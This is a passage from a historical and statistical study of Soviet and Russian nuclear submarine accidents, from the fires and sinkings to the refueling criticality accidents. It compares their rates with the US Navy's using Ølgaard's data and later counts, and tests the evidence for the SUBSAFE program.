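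Oxford University Press' *Innovation and safety in high-risk organizations* compares the two navies and argues that the Soviet Navy pushed its designs to the limit because it was in the weaker position. It adds that the Alfas were so troublesome that the navy retired all but one of them in 1990, and that the remaining one had a new conventional reactor. Polmar, in *Soviet Nuclear Submarines*, estimated in 1981 that a Leningrad yard had launched the first Alfa in about 1970, and that the class did not make its first operational deployment until 1979 or 1980. The Alfas are good evidence of technical ambition, but the gap of roughly a decade between launch and deployment suggests that the navy did not rush them to sea.

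### Fires at sea

Fires and explosions caused nearly four-fifths of the deaths in Reistad and Ølgaard's list of Soviet and Russian accidents. Some of the fires started with leaking oil. In September 1967, hydraulic oil leaked from a pipe in the bow of K-3 and caught fire at a lamp. Thirty-nine men died, some possibly from the carbon dioxide that the boat's extinguishing system released.

In February 1972, oil leaked from the rudder's hydraulic system on the submarine K-19 onto a device that removed carbon monoxide from the air, and caught fire. The crew had repaired a leak in that system a few days earlier. The sailor who found the fire went to wake the man responsible for the device instead of raising the alarm, and several men without gas masks lost consciousness. Twenty-eight men died in the fire and two more afterward. Twelve others spent more than three weeks trapped in a stern compartment,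 drinking water that condensed on the walls.

In June 1984, a sailor's clothes caught fire while he was working on electrical equipment aboard K-131, and 13 or 14 men died. Cox dates this fire to June 1989, when a different submarine, K-192, had a reactor leak.

Fire also led to the first sinking of a Soviet nuclear submarine. On April 8, 1970, K-8 was returning from a large exercise called Okean when fires broke out in two compartments at once. The Moscow Times' *The 5 Deadliest Submarine Accidents in Soviet and Russian History* (2019) attributes the fires to short circuits. The reactors shut down automatically, and the crew could not start the diesel engines. K-8 surfaced northwest of Spain, without power and full of fumes. The crew kept it afloat by pumping air into the rear ballast tanks, but the air ran out on April 10 and the submarine sank the next morning.

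Rule (2015) writes in *Harsh Orders From Soviet Command Authority Ashore* that the captain had ordered everyone to abandon ship, but his superiors countermanded the order once a towing vessel arrived. Rule and Cox both say that 52 men went back aboard and died. Other accounts give 52 as the total number of dead, including those the fire had already killed, and say 73 men survived. If Rule is right about the order, some of the men who died had already reached safety when the navy sent them back to save the boat.

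### The loss of Komsomolets

K-278, better known as Komsomolets, was a newer and far more advanced submarine, with a titanium hull that let it dive to about 3,000 feet. It caught fire in the Norwegian Sea on April 7, 1989. Ølgaard gives these times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:03 | Fire breaks out in the seventh compartment, at the stern |
| 11:14 | Komsomolets surfaces after its reactor has shut down |
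| 12:25 | The base confirms that it has received the distress signal |
| 13:27 | The crew establishes proper contact with the base |
| 16:24 | Explosions shake the hull, and water starts to enter |
| 17:06 | Komsomolets sinks |
| 18:20 | A supply ship picks up 30 survivors, three of whom die on the way to port |

The crew released freon, a gas that smothers flames, into the burning compartment. It should have put out the fire, but an electric arc cut into a compressed-air pipe, and the escaping air fed the flames. The same air system supplied the crew's breathing masks. Poisonous gas from the fire got into the system, and some of the men inhaled it through their masks.

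Of the 69 men aboard, 42 died, but the fire killed only about four. Most of the others drowned or died of cold while waiting for help. Wallace (1992), in *Komsomolets*, writes that headquarters spent time debating how to mount a rescue and the Soviet ships had to come from a base about thirteen hours away. Only one life raft, for 25 men, inflated properly. The navy did not ask Norway for help. Soviet critics suggested that it wanted to keep a secret prototype out of Western hands, but Wallace gives no direct evidence of this motive.

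The head of the official inquiry, Oleg Baklanov, said that faults in the electrical and hydraulic systems had contributed to the fire. Captain Ilya Kolton, a researcher at the Kurchatov nuclear institute, accused the navy's commander in a public letter of accepting submarines that were unfit for service. Yevgeny Chernov, a retired admiral who had commanded a large submarine base, blamed another admiral for sending Komsomolets to sea with an untrained crew. Kolton and Chernov knew the navy well, but their accusations are not proof.

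According to the CIA's *The Komsomolets Disaster*, Komsomolets went on operational patrols even though it was the only boat of its type. Using a prototype this way leaves less time to find its faults. But the boat's most ambitious feature, its deep-diving hull, did not start the fire, which broke out in ordinary machinery while the boat was well above its maximum depth.

### K-429 dives with its ventilation open

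In June 1983, the missile submarine K-429 was back at its Pacific base after a long voyage, in need of repairs and with its crew on leave. Tereshkin (2000), who interviewed the captain, Nikolay Suvorov, reports that Rear Admiral Oleg Yerofeyev ordered Suvorov to take the boat to an exercise. Suvorov objected until his superiors threatened him with a tribunal or expulsion from the Communist Party. He sailed with men from five crews and 120 people aboard instead of the regulation 87. Under the navy's rules, a submarine was not ready for operations if substitutes made up 30 percent of its crew.

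Yerofeyev told Suvorov to take K-429 straight to a firing range where the sea was about 2,000 meters deep. Suvorov insisted on first doing a test dive in a bay about 50 meters deep, which probably saved most of the people aboard. The ventilation system was still open when the submarine dived. Water poured into the fourth compartment, and the 14 men there shut down the reactor before they died.

Ølgaard summarizes a Russian account that adds several crew mistakes. Nobody had checked the boat's weight, and it was 60 tons too heavy. The depth gauges were off. When Suvorov tried to blow the ballast tanks, an operator used the wrong handle and released the air into the sea. K-429 settled on the bottom with 30 percent of its compressed air left, too little to lift it. The survivors put on diving gear and left through the torpedo tubes and other openings. Two died on the way out, bringing the death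 toll to 16.

The accounts disagree about why the emergency buoys and escape capsule were useless. Tereshkin says somebody had welded both to the hull, and that this was done to the buoys to keep them from getting lost at sea. Ølgaard's source says the boat was lying at too steep an angle to release them. Tereshkin also says nobody ashore noticed that K-429 was missing until two volunteers had swum to land, but according to Ølgaard's source, ships had seen air bubbles and given the alarm.

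Tereshkin relies heavily on Suvorov, who had good reason to blame his superiors. The two versions are still compatible on the main point, because the mistakes in the Russian account are the kind men make when they have never worked together. Chernov, who studied the case on an expert committee, also concluded that Suvorov's superiors forced him to sail. The immediate pressure was an exercise timetable, as with K-27.

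### Refueling without instruments

The worst accident in port happened during refueling. Control rods keep a reactor shut down when they are fully in the core. In early Soviet submarine reactors, the rods could remain attached to the drive mechanisms on the lid. If workers raised the lid without detaching the rods, the rods came out of the core too, and the reactor could start.

On August 10, 1985, after loading new fuel into the submarine K-431 at Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok, workers found that the reactor lid was not seated properly. They raised it with the control rods attached, which the regulations forbade. A beam above the lid should have stopped it from rising too far, but the beam was in the wrong place. This led to an uncontrolled chain reaction, known as a criticality accident. The steam explosion burst the hull and threw a fuel element 70 to 80 meters, and the fire that followed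 took four hours to control. Ten people died, and ten more developed radiation sickness.

A very similar accident had happened 20 years earlier. In February 1965, workers in Severodvinsk, on the White Sea, raised the lid of a reactor on K-11 too far, also because a beam was in the wrong place. By one account they did not understand why the reactor had started, and they made the same mistake again a few days later. Seven people suffered radiation injuries.

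Soviet yards had three other criticality accidents:

- On K-140, in 1968, somebody had wired the control rods incorrectly. A test that should have pushed the rods into the reactor pulled them out.
- On K-320, in 1970, the flow of water during a test lifted out temporary rods that workers had not fixed firmly enough.
- On K-222, in 1980, yard workers switched on the power to the rods while the crew was at lunch.

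In all five cases, the instruments that would have warned of a growing chain reaction were not working or not switched on. Switching them on would have taken little time compared with a weeks-long refueling, so lack of time is a poor explanation for leaving them off. Neither Ølgaard nor Reistad and Ølgaard mention a deadline at Chazhma Bay. The repetition of the K-11 accident suggests a failure to learn instead. Secrecy may have kept the lesson from the Pacific yards, but nobody has shown this.

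### The missile tube on K-219

On October 3, 1986, the missile submarine K-219 was on patrol in the Atlantic, about 700 miles from Bermuda. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the seal on a missile tube's hatch failed. Seawater entered the tube and mixed with the missile's fuel, producing heat and toxic gas. A crewman tried to vent the tube, but the tube exploded and threw the missile into the sea.

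K-219 surfaced, but poisonous gas forced the crew out of the missile compartment. Hours later, a short circuit apparently prevented one reactor from shutting down completely. Two men entered the reactor compartment to push the control rods in by hand. One had to leave because he was suffocating. The other finished the job but could not get out because rising air pressure on the other side held the door shut. K-219 sank on October 6 after an attempt to tow it failed. Accounts of the death toll range from four to six.

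Neither the National Security Archive nor Ølgaard says that anyone knew of the hatch leak before K-219 sailed, though people often describe it as a known defect. Ølgaard mentions a Western report of a fatal missile-tube accident on the same submarine in 1973 but discards it because Russian sources denied it. K-27 and K-429 are better examples of submarines that sailed with known defects. Rule reports that commanders ashore were upset with K-219's captain, Igor Britanov, for failing to resume his patrol after the explosion, which suggests that they cared more about the mission than about the state of the boat.

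### A fleet that outgrew its yards and crews

The Soviet Union began building three classes of nuclear submarine almost at once, the November attack boats, the Hotel missile boats and the Echo cruise missile boats. According to Polmar, all three used the same type of reactor plant, and Soviet yards often started series production before thoroughly proving a design. The United States built one each of Nautilus and Seawolf and then four Skate-class boats, but Soviet yards completed 56 submarines in their first three classes. A weak steam generator or a missing emergency system could therefore end up in dozens of boats.

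The early start of series production probably did more harm than the pace that followed. By Polmar's figures, Soviet yards completed 77 nuclear submarines from 1961 through 1970, and American yards completed 78. Soviet yards pulled far ahead only in the 1970s, with 95 boats to 30, and Reistad and Ølgaard found that these later generations had fewer accidents per boat than the first, so fast building alone does not explain the accidents.

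Planners set production targets, and managers often met them by "storming", a rush to finish work just before the deadline. Wallace gives the example of the nuclear ship Rossiya. In 1988 its chief physicist, who had been on watch for five days without relief because of an ambitious plan, gave a wrong order to open a valve and nearly caused a meltdown. Wallace calls Rossiya a submarine, but it was an icebreaker, so the incident is only indirect evidence about the navy. Reistad and Ølgaard speculate that the navy "may well" have put rapid growth ahead of safety in the 1960s.

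The bases and repair yards could not keep up with the number of boats. Reistad and Ølgaard calculate that first-generation submarines operated for an average of about 1,000 days each, which would be less than a tenth of K-19's almost 30 years in service. Some of the idle time was probably deliberate, because the navy kept many boats ready in port. But almost every first-generation submarine had at least one accident that required long repairs, and yards often refueled the reactors during the same visits.

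Polmar writes that most enlisted men were conscripts serving three years, and few of them stayed longer. Conscripts were close to discharge by the time they knew a submarine well. The officers had more training and experience, with five years at a naval academy and often long service on the same boat. This difference may be why the Soviet accounts so often describe an officer or a few specialists improvising a rescue after basic equipment or routine work had failed.

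### More room for error

Soviet submarines had some safety margins that American boats lacked. Most had a double hull, with the ballast tanks between a strong inner hull and a lighter outer one. They also had more reserve buoyancy, the extra lift that lets a surfaced submarine stay afloat when part of it floods. It was commonly a quarter or more of the surfaced weight in Soviet boats and usually closer to an eighth in American nuclear submarines.

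The Soviet boats' large reserve buoyancy saved lives. Komsomolets surfaced within 11 minutes of the fire starting, although its reactor had shut down, and floated for almost six hours. K-8 floated for more than two days, and K-219 stayed afloat long enough for most of its crew to leave. Nobody survived the sinking of the American submarines Thresher and Scorpion. The comparison is rough, because the accidents were different, and a boat with little reserve buoyancy might also have survived a fire on the surface.

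Most early Soviet submarines also had two reactors, while almost all American submarines had one. Reistad and Ølgaard see this as deliberate insurance against failures, which made sense for designs that had received little testing. The second reactor brought K-27 home, and K-19 most of the way. But it also added another set of pipes, pumps and steam generators that could leak.

Several Soviet classes carried an escape capsule, which no American submarine had, but the capsules' record is poor. The capsule on K-429 could not leave the boat. The one on Komsomolets did not come free until the submarine had sunk hundreds of meters, and only one of the five men inside survived. Kolton said that the navy had never tested the capsule at its maximum depth and that senior commanders had known since 1988 about structural faults in similar capsules.

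### Secret inquiries and real repairs

The Soviet Navy investigated its accidents, but it kept the results from the public and sometimes from its own submariners. It did not release details of the loss of K-8 until 1991, according to Bellona. Survivors of the K-19 accident had to sign promises not to discuss it, and many waited decades to learn that they had a right to compensation. In 2002 Bellona asked the Russian defense ministry to declassify information about accidents on 15 submarines. The navy's commander replied that he knew of only one, the K-19 accident, which was the subject of a recent Hollywood film.

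After K-429 sank, a court sentenced Suvorov to ten years in prison and the officer in charge of the fifth compartment to eight. Yerofeyev, who had ordered the boat to sea, later became commander of the Northern Fleet. Chernov said his committee found that the navy had concealed the real causes from other submariners. A captain who read only the verdict would have learned to avoid Suvorov's diving errors, but not that hastily assembled crews were dangerous. The navy raised and repaired K-429, but it sank again at its mooring in September 1985.

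The navy did spend heavily on some repairs. It replaced the entire reactor compartments of K-3 and K-5. Ølgaard writes that K-3's original compartment was not good enough, so in that case the navy raised the standard without waiting for a disaster. K-11 and K-19 received new compartments after their accidents. A navy that regarded its boats as disposable would have had little reason to do this work.

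Soviet designers also learned from the accidents. Reistad and Ølgaard cite a Russian study that says the kind of refueling accident that struck K-11 and K-431 cannot happen on second- and third-generation submarines. But in 1985 the navy was still refueling first-generation boats, on which workers could lift the control rods out with the reactor lid. After losing Thresher, the US Navy made safety changes to its older submarines, though slowly, as Scorpion showed. Soviet improvements came mostly with new classes, while the oldest and most dangerous reactors stayed in service for decades.

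### Accidents after the Soviet Union

Serious accidents continued after the race ended in 1991, though less often. Reistad and Ølgaard attribute the decline to safer designs, but also to the Russian Navy having fewer submarines and being unable to afford to send them to sea as much. In 1996 the navy received only 30 percent of its budget, according to Bellona's *Naval nuclear waste management in northwest Russia* (1998). Western media reported that a power company cut off a base near Murmansk over an unpaid bill while a submarine there was using the electricity to cool a reactor, and that soldiers forced the staff at gunpoint to switch it back on. Even without a competitor, a shortage of money can cause the same kind of accident as a race.

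The Kursk, a large missile submarine, sank during an exercise in the Barents Sea on August 12, 2000, with 118 people aboard. The official investigation found that a hydrogen peroxide torpedo had failed and caused an explosion. Twenty-three men survived the explosion in a compartment near the stern. Cox writes that seawater then got into a chemical oxygen generator and caused a flash fire that killed the men or used up their air. The government turned down foreign help at first. After a week it let in Norwegian divers, who opened an escape hatch in less than an hour, but everyone was dead. Accepting help sooner might not have saved the men, since it is unclear how long they lived. Even so, the delay repeated the mistake of 1989, when Komsomolets sank within reach of Norwegian rescuers.

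Some later accidents also involved overdue maintenance and overcrowding. In 2006 a fire killed two men on K-414, and the navy's commander said the submarine was long overdue for maintenance (Bellona, 2006). In 2008 a submarine widely believed to be the new Nerpa released its fire-extinguishing gas by mistake during trials, killing 20 people. It was carrying 208 people, nearly three times the usual crew (Bellona, 2008). K-429 had also been overcrowded. Repairs remain slow. *Nuclear-powered Leopard heads to sea after 15 years of modernisation* (Nilsen, 2026) describes an attack submarine that entered a yard in 2011 and left it in June 2026. The US Navy has also had long waits for repairs, as with USS Boise.

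On July 1, 2019, fire broke out in the battery compartment of Losharik, a small nuclear submarine that Russia uses for secret work on the seabed. The Barents Observer's *TASS* (2024) says that it was returning from training, reportedly its last before a mission. Fourteen men died, including seven captains of the highest rank. Some of the crew had begun to pass out and asked to move to the larger submarine carrying Losharik, according to The War Zone's *Russia’s Fire-Damaged “Losharik” Spy Submarine Heads For Repairs As New Details Emerge*. The larger submarine's captain agreed and sent four men to help, who also died.

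Investigators told Kommersant that a leading theory for the Losharik fire was the failure of a new Russian-made lithium-ion battery, which had replaced an older, proven type (Taipei Times, 2019). If so, the navy had again sent new technology to sea before it was reliable, as it had with K-27 and the Alfas. But the theory came from a leak, and other reports said the cause of the battery explosion was unknown. The defense ministry announced the fire a day late, and Russia then repaired the submarine. Outsiders were still trying to find out where the navy kept it in 2026, when The Insider's *Satellite imagery reveals suspected hideout for ultra-secret Losharik submersible* described a researcher's search through satellite pictures of a base on the Kola Peninsula.

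## Comparing the accident rates of the two navies

The Soviet Union built more nuclear submarines than the United States, and most of them carried two reactors, so the Soviet Navy would have had more accidents even if both navies had been equally careful. A fair comparison divides accidents by time in service, usually measured in reactor-years (one reactor in service for one year). By that measure, Soviet ships had serious accidents three to four times as often as Western ones. The gap is wider when accidents are counted per boat and widest for reactor accidents, but it nearly disappears for sinkings and deaths.

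### Ølgaard's count

Ølgaard's 1996 study is still the best starting point because it applied the same rules to both sides. He examined 61 events, of which 54 were Soviet or Russian, six American and one French. He looked for sinkings, fires, explosions, seawater leaks, serious radiation exposure and damage to the propulsion plant. After he discarded the reports he did not believe, 35 Soviet or Russian events, five American and one French remained. The one report he rejected about the US Navy was a Russian claim that a reactor accident killed four people in 1954. He suspected it was a confused version of the 1961 accident at SL-1, a US Army reactor in Idaho, which killed three.

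He then estimated how long each country's ship reactors had been in service by 1994. The United States had about 3,600 reactor-years, Britain and France 500 together, and the Soviet Union and Russia 7,700. He called an event severe if it sank the ship, led the navy to replace the reactors or retire the ship, or killed more than five people. For all Soviet events the division is:

35 ÷ 7,700 ≈ 0.0045, or 4.5 per thousand reactor-years

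| | Soviet and Russian | Western | Ratio of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor-years to 1994 | 7,700 | 4,100 | |
| All events | 35 | 6 | |
| Per thousand reactor-years | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Severe events | 20 | 3 | |
| Per thousand reactor-years | 2.6 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| Reactor accidents | 16 | 0 | |
| Per thousand reactor-years | 2.1 | 0 | |

Ølgaard concluded that the Western record was better by a factor of 3 to 4. The severe Western events were the losses of Thresher and Scorpion and a 1994 steam explosion that killed ten men on the French submarine Emeraude. The American rate alone was about 0.6 severe events per thousand reactor-years, and the Soviet rate was almost five times as high.

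### Reactors, boats and days at sea

Reactor-years are a good unit for comparing reactors but a poor one for comparing the risk of fire, because a submarine with two reactors is not twice as likely to have an oil leak in its bow. Since many Soviet submarines had two reactors, the measure also makes the Soviet fleet look safer than it was for its crews, who faced the risks of the whole boat.

A later survey provides the conversion. Reistad, Hustveit and Roudak (2008), in *Operational and accident survey of Russian nuclear submarines for risk assessments*, estimated that Russian nuclear submarines had 4,991 years in service between 1959 and 2007, and their reactors 9,335. That is 1.87 reactors per boat. Applied to Ølgaard's total, it gives:

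7,700 ÷ 1.87 ≈ 4,100 boat-years

The Soviet total of 4,100 boat-years equals the Western total in reactor-years. If each Western ship had one reactor, the raw counts can be compared directly, with 35 Soviet events against 6 Western ones and 20 severe Soviet events against 3. The Soviet rate per boat is then about six times the Western rate for all events and almost seven times for severe ones. The true gap is probably a little smaller, because American aircraft carriers and cruisers had two or more reactors each, and USS Enterprise had eight. If the Western total were 10% lower in ship-years than in reactor-years, the ratios would fall to about 5 and 6.

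These ratios are rough because they are based on so few Western accidents. With 20 severe Soviet events and three Western ones, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio per boat runs from about 2 to 35. The data therefore show that Soviet boats were more dangerous, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

A boat-year also counts a submarine in port the same as one on patrol. Reistad and Ølgaard estimate that first-generation Soviet boats operated for less than a tenth of their time in service. The Day's *Major submarine accidents remain isolated but costly* reports that about 17 of the US Navy's 71 submarines (24 percent) were deployed on a typical day in the early 2010s. These figures come from different decades, so they cannot give an exact correction, but they suggest that the gap in accident rates was at least twice as wide per day at sea as per boat-year. This correction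 applies only to accidents at sea, since the Soviet refueling accidents happened in shipyards.

### Sixteen reactor accidents against none

The 16 Soviet reactor accidents consist of nine in which a reactor lost its cooling, five criticality accidents and two for which Ølgaard found no details. If Western reactors had failed at the Soviet rate, the expected number of Western accidents would have been:

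16 ÷ 7,700 × 4,100 ≈ 8.5

When accidents happen independently at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none when 8.5 are expected is e^−8.5, or about 1 in 5,000. This overstates the case slightly because it treats the Soviet rate as exactly known. A more careful test assumes that both sides had the same unknown rate and asks how likely it is that all 16 accidents would fall on the Soviet side, which had 7,700 of the 11,800 reactor-years:

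(7,700 ÷ 11,800)^16 ≈ 0.001

That is about 1 in 900, so luck is still a poor explanation.

The result also depends on what counts as a reactor accident. In April 1973 the American submarine USS Guardfish had a small leak in its reactor's cooling circuit, which the crew repaired at sea without help. Ølgaard kept this among his 41 events but did not treat it as a reactor accident. He did count a 1966 accident on the Soviet civilian icebreaker Lenin, in which an operator drained the water from a reactor before refueling and some of the fuel melted. With Guardfish added and Lenin removed, the count is 15 Soviet accidents to 1 American. If the two navies had equal accident rates, the chance of a split this uneven would still be only about 1 in 100.

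By a standard rule of thumb, a record of no accidents in 4,100 reactor-years is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 ÷ 4,100, or 0.7 per thousand reactor-years, about a third of the Soviet rate. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear-Powered Ships* puts the US Navy's total at 6,200 reactor-years by 2021, which lowers the upper limit to about 0.5 per thousand. The same industry body reports a Russian claim of 7,000 reactor-years. That is fewer than either Ølgaard or Reistad and colleagues estimated, so using it would raise the calculated Russian rate.

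The credit for this part of the record belongs to Naval Reactors, not to SUBSAFE.

### Sinkings and deaths

The gap between the navies is much smaller for boats lost at sea. When Ølgaard wrote, five nuclear submarines lay on the seabed after accidents during operations, two American and three Soviet. The loss rate was 0.6 per thousand reactor-years for the United States and about 0.7 per thousand boat-years for the Soviet Union. Including K-429, which the Soviet navy raised, brings the Soviet figure to about 1.

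The two navies' death rates were also close, at about 60 per thousand years in service. The sinkings of Thresher and Scorpion killed 228 people. The Soviet accidents described in the previous section killed about 220 people by 1994, and Cox adds 27 who died in K-56's collision off Vladivostok in 1973. The true Soviet toll is probably somewhat higher, since these are only the better-known accidents. Soviet crews were more likely to have a serious accident, but also more likely to have survivors when they did, partly because their boats had more reserve buoyancy.

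The two navies differ more in when their losses happened. The US Navy has not lost a nuclear submarine at sea since Scorpion in May 1968. Since then, the Soviet and Russian navies have lost K-8, K-429, K-219, Komsomolets and Kursk. If the two fleets had equal time in service and equal risk, the chance that all five sinkings would be Soviet or Russian is 1 in 32. This suggests that the risks differed, but it is weaker evidence than the reactor record.

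Oxford University Press's comparison also starts after the loss of Thresher in 1963. It counts at least 15 major Soviet accidents that destroyed a boat or badly damaged its reactor, against one American loss, Scorpion. But its claim that the US Navy otherwise had no accidents goes too far. In 2005, for example, USS San Francisco hit an underwater mountain at high speed, killing one man and injuring 25.

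### Accidents missing from both lists

Ølgaard warned that his Western list might be less complete than his Soviet one, because by 1996 more information was available about Soviet accidents. He thought the US Navy might have been better at avoiding publicity. Cox's list, which the Navy published 22 years later, supports the warning, since it includes two accidents on American nuclear submarines that Ølgaard did not mention. In 1960 an oxygen fire on USS Sargo at Pearl Harbor set off two torpedoes and killed a crewman, and in 1969 the unfinished USS Guitarro flooded and sank at a shipyard pier.

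Ølgaard generally left out accidents in port, which may explain why he omitted Sargo and Guitarro. But he included the Soviet criticality accidents, all of which happened in shipyards. Adding Sargo and Guitarro raises the Western total to eight events and cuts the overall gap per reactor-year from a factor of 3.1 to 2.3.

To match the Soviet rate of severe accidents per reactor-year, the West would have needed about eight more severe accidents that were never disclosed, each sinking or disabling a ship or killing more than five people. It would have been hard to hide that many from sailors' families, the press and Congress for decades. Matching the rate for all events would take about 13 more, many of which could be minor. Undisclosed events of that kind are more plausible, since Ølgaard knew of the 1962 flooding aboard USS Skate only from media reports.

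Ølgaard's Soviet total is probably too low as well. Of the 15 submarines whose accident records Bellona wanted Russia to declassify, he identified only K-19 by number, though a few of the others may have been involved in events he listed without a number.

Ølgaard could check the worst reactor accidents against physical evidence, because a reactor with melted or jammed fuel is hard to empty and hard to hide. In 1993 the Russian president's office published a list of the reactors that the navy had dumped at sea. Ølgaard matched the dumped reactors that still contained fuel, and the damaged ones awaiting disposal, to accidents he already knew about. He found ten ships, including Lenin. The match is good evidence that he had found most of the Soviet accidents that ruined a reactor.

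### Later counts

Drawing on better sources, Reistad and colleagues listed 165 safety-related events on Russian nuclear submarines, almost five times as many as Ølgaard, but they classified only 17 as accidents. They found 14 accidents involving a loss of coolant and seven criticality events, a rate of about 2.2 per thousand reactor-years, which is close to Ølgaard's rate of 2.1 for reactor accidents.

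They also found that the accident rate started high and settled at a lower level as the technology matured, and that it differed clearly between boat generations and between water-cooled and metal-cooled reactors. An average over the whole period therefore makes the early boats look safer than they were and the later ones more dangerous. A cluster of events from 1984 to 1987 did not fit their statistical model.

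*Silent Dangers* (Benda, Chandra and colleagues, 2019), a study by graduate students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, cataloged 483 cases from six countries between 1958 and 2019. The largest category was collisions, with 112 cases. Ølgaard had left collisions out because he believed that none had caused a serious accident, although the collision that killed 27 people on K-56 appears in his own catalog. American submarines were especially exposed to collisions because some spent 90-day missions collecting intelligence in or near Soviet waters.

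The students divided the number of cases in each class of submarine by the number of boats and by the years between the first launch and the last retirement. The Soviet Hotel class, which included K-19, had the highest rate, at 0.22 cases per boat per year. The November class had a rate of 0.071, only 1.6 times the American average of 0.044, and the Echo II class had a rate of 0.056.

The small gap between the two navies' accident rates probably reflects differences in reporting as much as differences in safety. Benda and colleagues relied mainly on English-language sources, which cover minor American collisions and groundings better than Soviet ones. They expected Russian-speaking researchers to find more Soviet cases, particularly minor ones. They also calculated the rates as if every boat had been in service for the whole life of its class, which makes the rates too low, especially for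 classes built over many years.

The Navy's own records show how much depends on the definition. According to The Day, the Naval Safety Center recorded 906 accidents on American submarines from fiscal year 2005 through 2013, of which only 18 were in the most serious category. Many of the others were electric shocks or injuries during repairs. With 71 submarines, that comes to about 1.4 accidents per boat per year:

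| Count | What it includes | American or Western rate per thousand boat-years | Soviet or Russian rate per thousand boat-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ølgaard, severe events | Ships lost or retired, reactors replaced, more than five deaths | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| Ølgaard, all events | Also smaller fires, leaks and propulsion failures | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Reistad and colleagues | All known safety-related events | No count | 33 |
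| Benda and colleagues | Also collisions, groundings and snagged fishing nets | 44 | 71 (November class) |
| The Day | Every accident reported to the safety center | About 1,400 | No count |

Accident counts from different rows cannot be meaningfully compared. Setting the Navy's 906 accidents beside Ølgaard's 35, for example, would wrongly suggest that American submarines were far more dangerous. The gap between the two navies within a row widens as the accidents become more serious, as one would expect if minor Soviet accidents often went unreported. Severe accidents are therefore the better basis for comparison.

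### Testing the claim for SUBSAFE

The Navy makes its case for SUBSAFE by comparing American submarine losses before and after 1963. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years, and only Scorpion after that. At the old rate, it would have lost about 21 more by the end of 2026.

The comparison is accurate but flatters SUBSAFE, because submarines of 1915 were small, primitive boats that spent much of their time on the surface among other ships. Cox lists four that sank after collisions between 1917 and 1927, a type of accident that SUBSAFE does not address. He notes that the total depends on whether it includes boats that sank before entering service, after leaving it or in a shipyard. Another account by the Naval History and Heritage Command gives at least 23 accidental losses since 1863.

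A fairer baseline starts after the Second World War. From 1946 to 1963, Cox lists only three submarines that sank at sea while in service: Cochino, Stickleback and Thresher. This baseline is still biased, because the Navy created SUBSAFE in response to the loss of Thresher, so a count that stops in 1963 is sure to end with a disaster. Leaving out Thresher would remove the bias, but the baseline would then exclude the kind of accident the program was meant to prevent.

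| Baseline | Losses | Losses expected in 1964–2026 at the same rate | Actual losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1915–1963 | 16 in 49 years | 21 | 1 |
| 1946–1963 | 3 in 18 years | 10 or 11 | 1 |
| 1946–1962, without Thresher | 2 in 17 years | 7 | 1 |

The improvement is still large when measured against the postwar baselines, but the evidence for it is much weaker. If the risk had never changed, the chance of at least three of the four losses since 1946 falling in the first 18 years would be about 4 percent. Without Thresher, the corresponding chance would be about 12 percent.

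Submarines also became safer in other navies. *A 60-year statistical assessment* gives 0.92 sinkings a year per 500 submarines from 1946 to 1974, and 0.31 from 1975 to 2005. These figures must include foreign navies, because no American submarine in service sank at sea in the later period. If the US Navy's loss rate had only fallen by the same two-thirds, the postwar baseline would predict three or four losses since 1963, and the chance of one loss or none would be about one in seven.

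Of the three postwar losses before SUBSAFE, only Thresher's probably involved the hazards that the program covers. Cochino sank after an electrical fire and battery explosions, and Stickleback sank after a destroyer escort rammed it. One sinking from the hazards SUBSAFE covers in 18 years and none in the next 63 is too little data to measure the program's effect.

The comparison with the Soviet Navy does not show whether SUBSAFE worked, because SUBSAFE was meant to prevent flooding and most of the accidents on Ølgaard's Soviet list were fires and reactor accidents. Three of his five American events were seawater leaks, though the last of these is a doubtful press report from 1967. A count of later failures that did not sink a submarine, like the brazed-joint failures before Thresher was lost, would be much stronger evidence for or against SUBSAFE than the list of sinkings.

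## What accidents and delay cost each side

Under the decision rule in the first section, a navy does less safety work if it loses less from an accident or more from a month of delay. Either difference could help explain why Soviet submarines had serious accidents so much more often than American ones.

### Losses both navies bore

Either government stood to lose a crew, a boat and some of its secrets in an accident. The two navies' death rates were about the same, but the Soviet Navy probably lost more working time to accidents. K-123 spent eight or nine years out of service after its coolant froze, and almost every first-generation Soviet boat needed long repairs after at least one accident. A Soviet planner who cared only about having submarines at sea would have had good reason to install emergency cooling that worked. Both navies suffered from their own carelessness, so the harm it did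 them cannot alone explain why the Americans took more care.

Losing a nuclear submarine reduced the American and Soviet nuclear fleets by about the same share. In 1969 the United States had 82 nuclear submarines and the Soviet Union at least 65. Counting diesel boats, which made up most of the Soviet fleet, the US Navy had 143 submarines and the Soviet Navy about 375, so one sinking removed 0.7 percent of the American force and 0.3 percent of the Soviet one. Rickover gave these fleet sizes at a closed hearing on April 23, 1969. Congress published the unclassified record as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Naval nuclear propulsion program* (1969), and theleansubmariner's *Why it mattered* (2019), a blog post by a retired submariner, includes a long extract.

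Rickover put the U.S. Navy's spending on building nuclear ships at $13.4 billion in testimony printed in the House Committee on Appropriations' *Department of Defense Appropriations for 1971* (1970). Congress had authorized 118 of them, an average of about $114 million each, although the total includes aircraft carriers and spare reactor cores. The Navy estimated in 1967 that SUBSAFE would cost at least $700 million, about as much as six average ships. The program would have had to prevent about six sinkings to pay for itself in ships alone, and the more cautious estimates in the previous section suggest that it prevented fewer.

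A better argument is that each American boat had to do more than a Soviet one. Duncan describes a force that "had to depend on excellence instead of numbers". In 1967 a Pentagon analysis led by Alain Enthoven, an assistant secretary of defense, estimated that in a war the Soviet Union would lose about 25 submarines for every one the United States lost. If that was right, an American boat lost in peacetime was worth many Soviet ones.

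Enthoven instead took the estimate to show that each additional boat added less than the one before, just as a third missile fired at a target may raise the chance of a hit only from 75 to 87 percent. At the end of 1967 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, set a limit of 69 nuclear attack submarines, four more than the Navy already had in service, under construction or authorized. By this reasoning, losing one boat would have done little military harm. Rickover thought the analysis dangerously optimistic. Given this disagreement, the military value of a single boat is weak evidence for a large American loss.

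### What else a sinking put at risk

The 41 Polaris missile submarines gave the United States a stronger reason to fear accidents. By February 1970 they had completed 750 patrols and spent more than 45,000 days submerged, about 60 days per patrol. They deterred an attack only if Moscow believed they could stay hidden and fire. A sinking caused by bad workmanship would have raised the question of how many others had the same fault.

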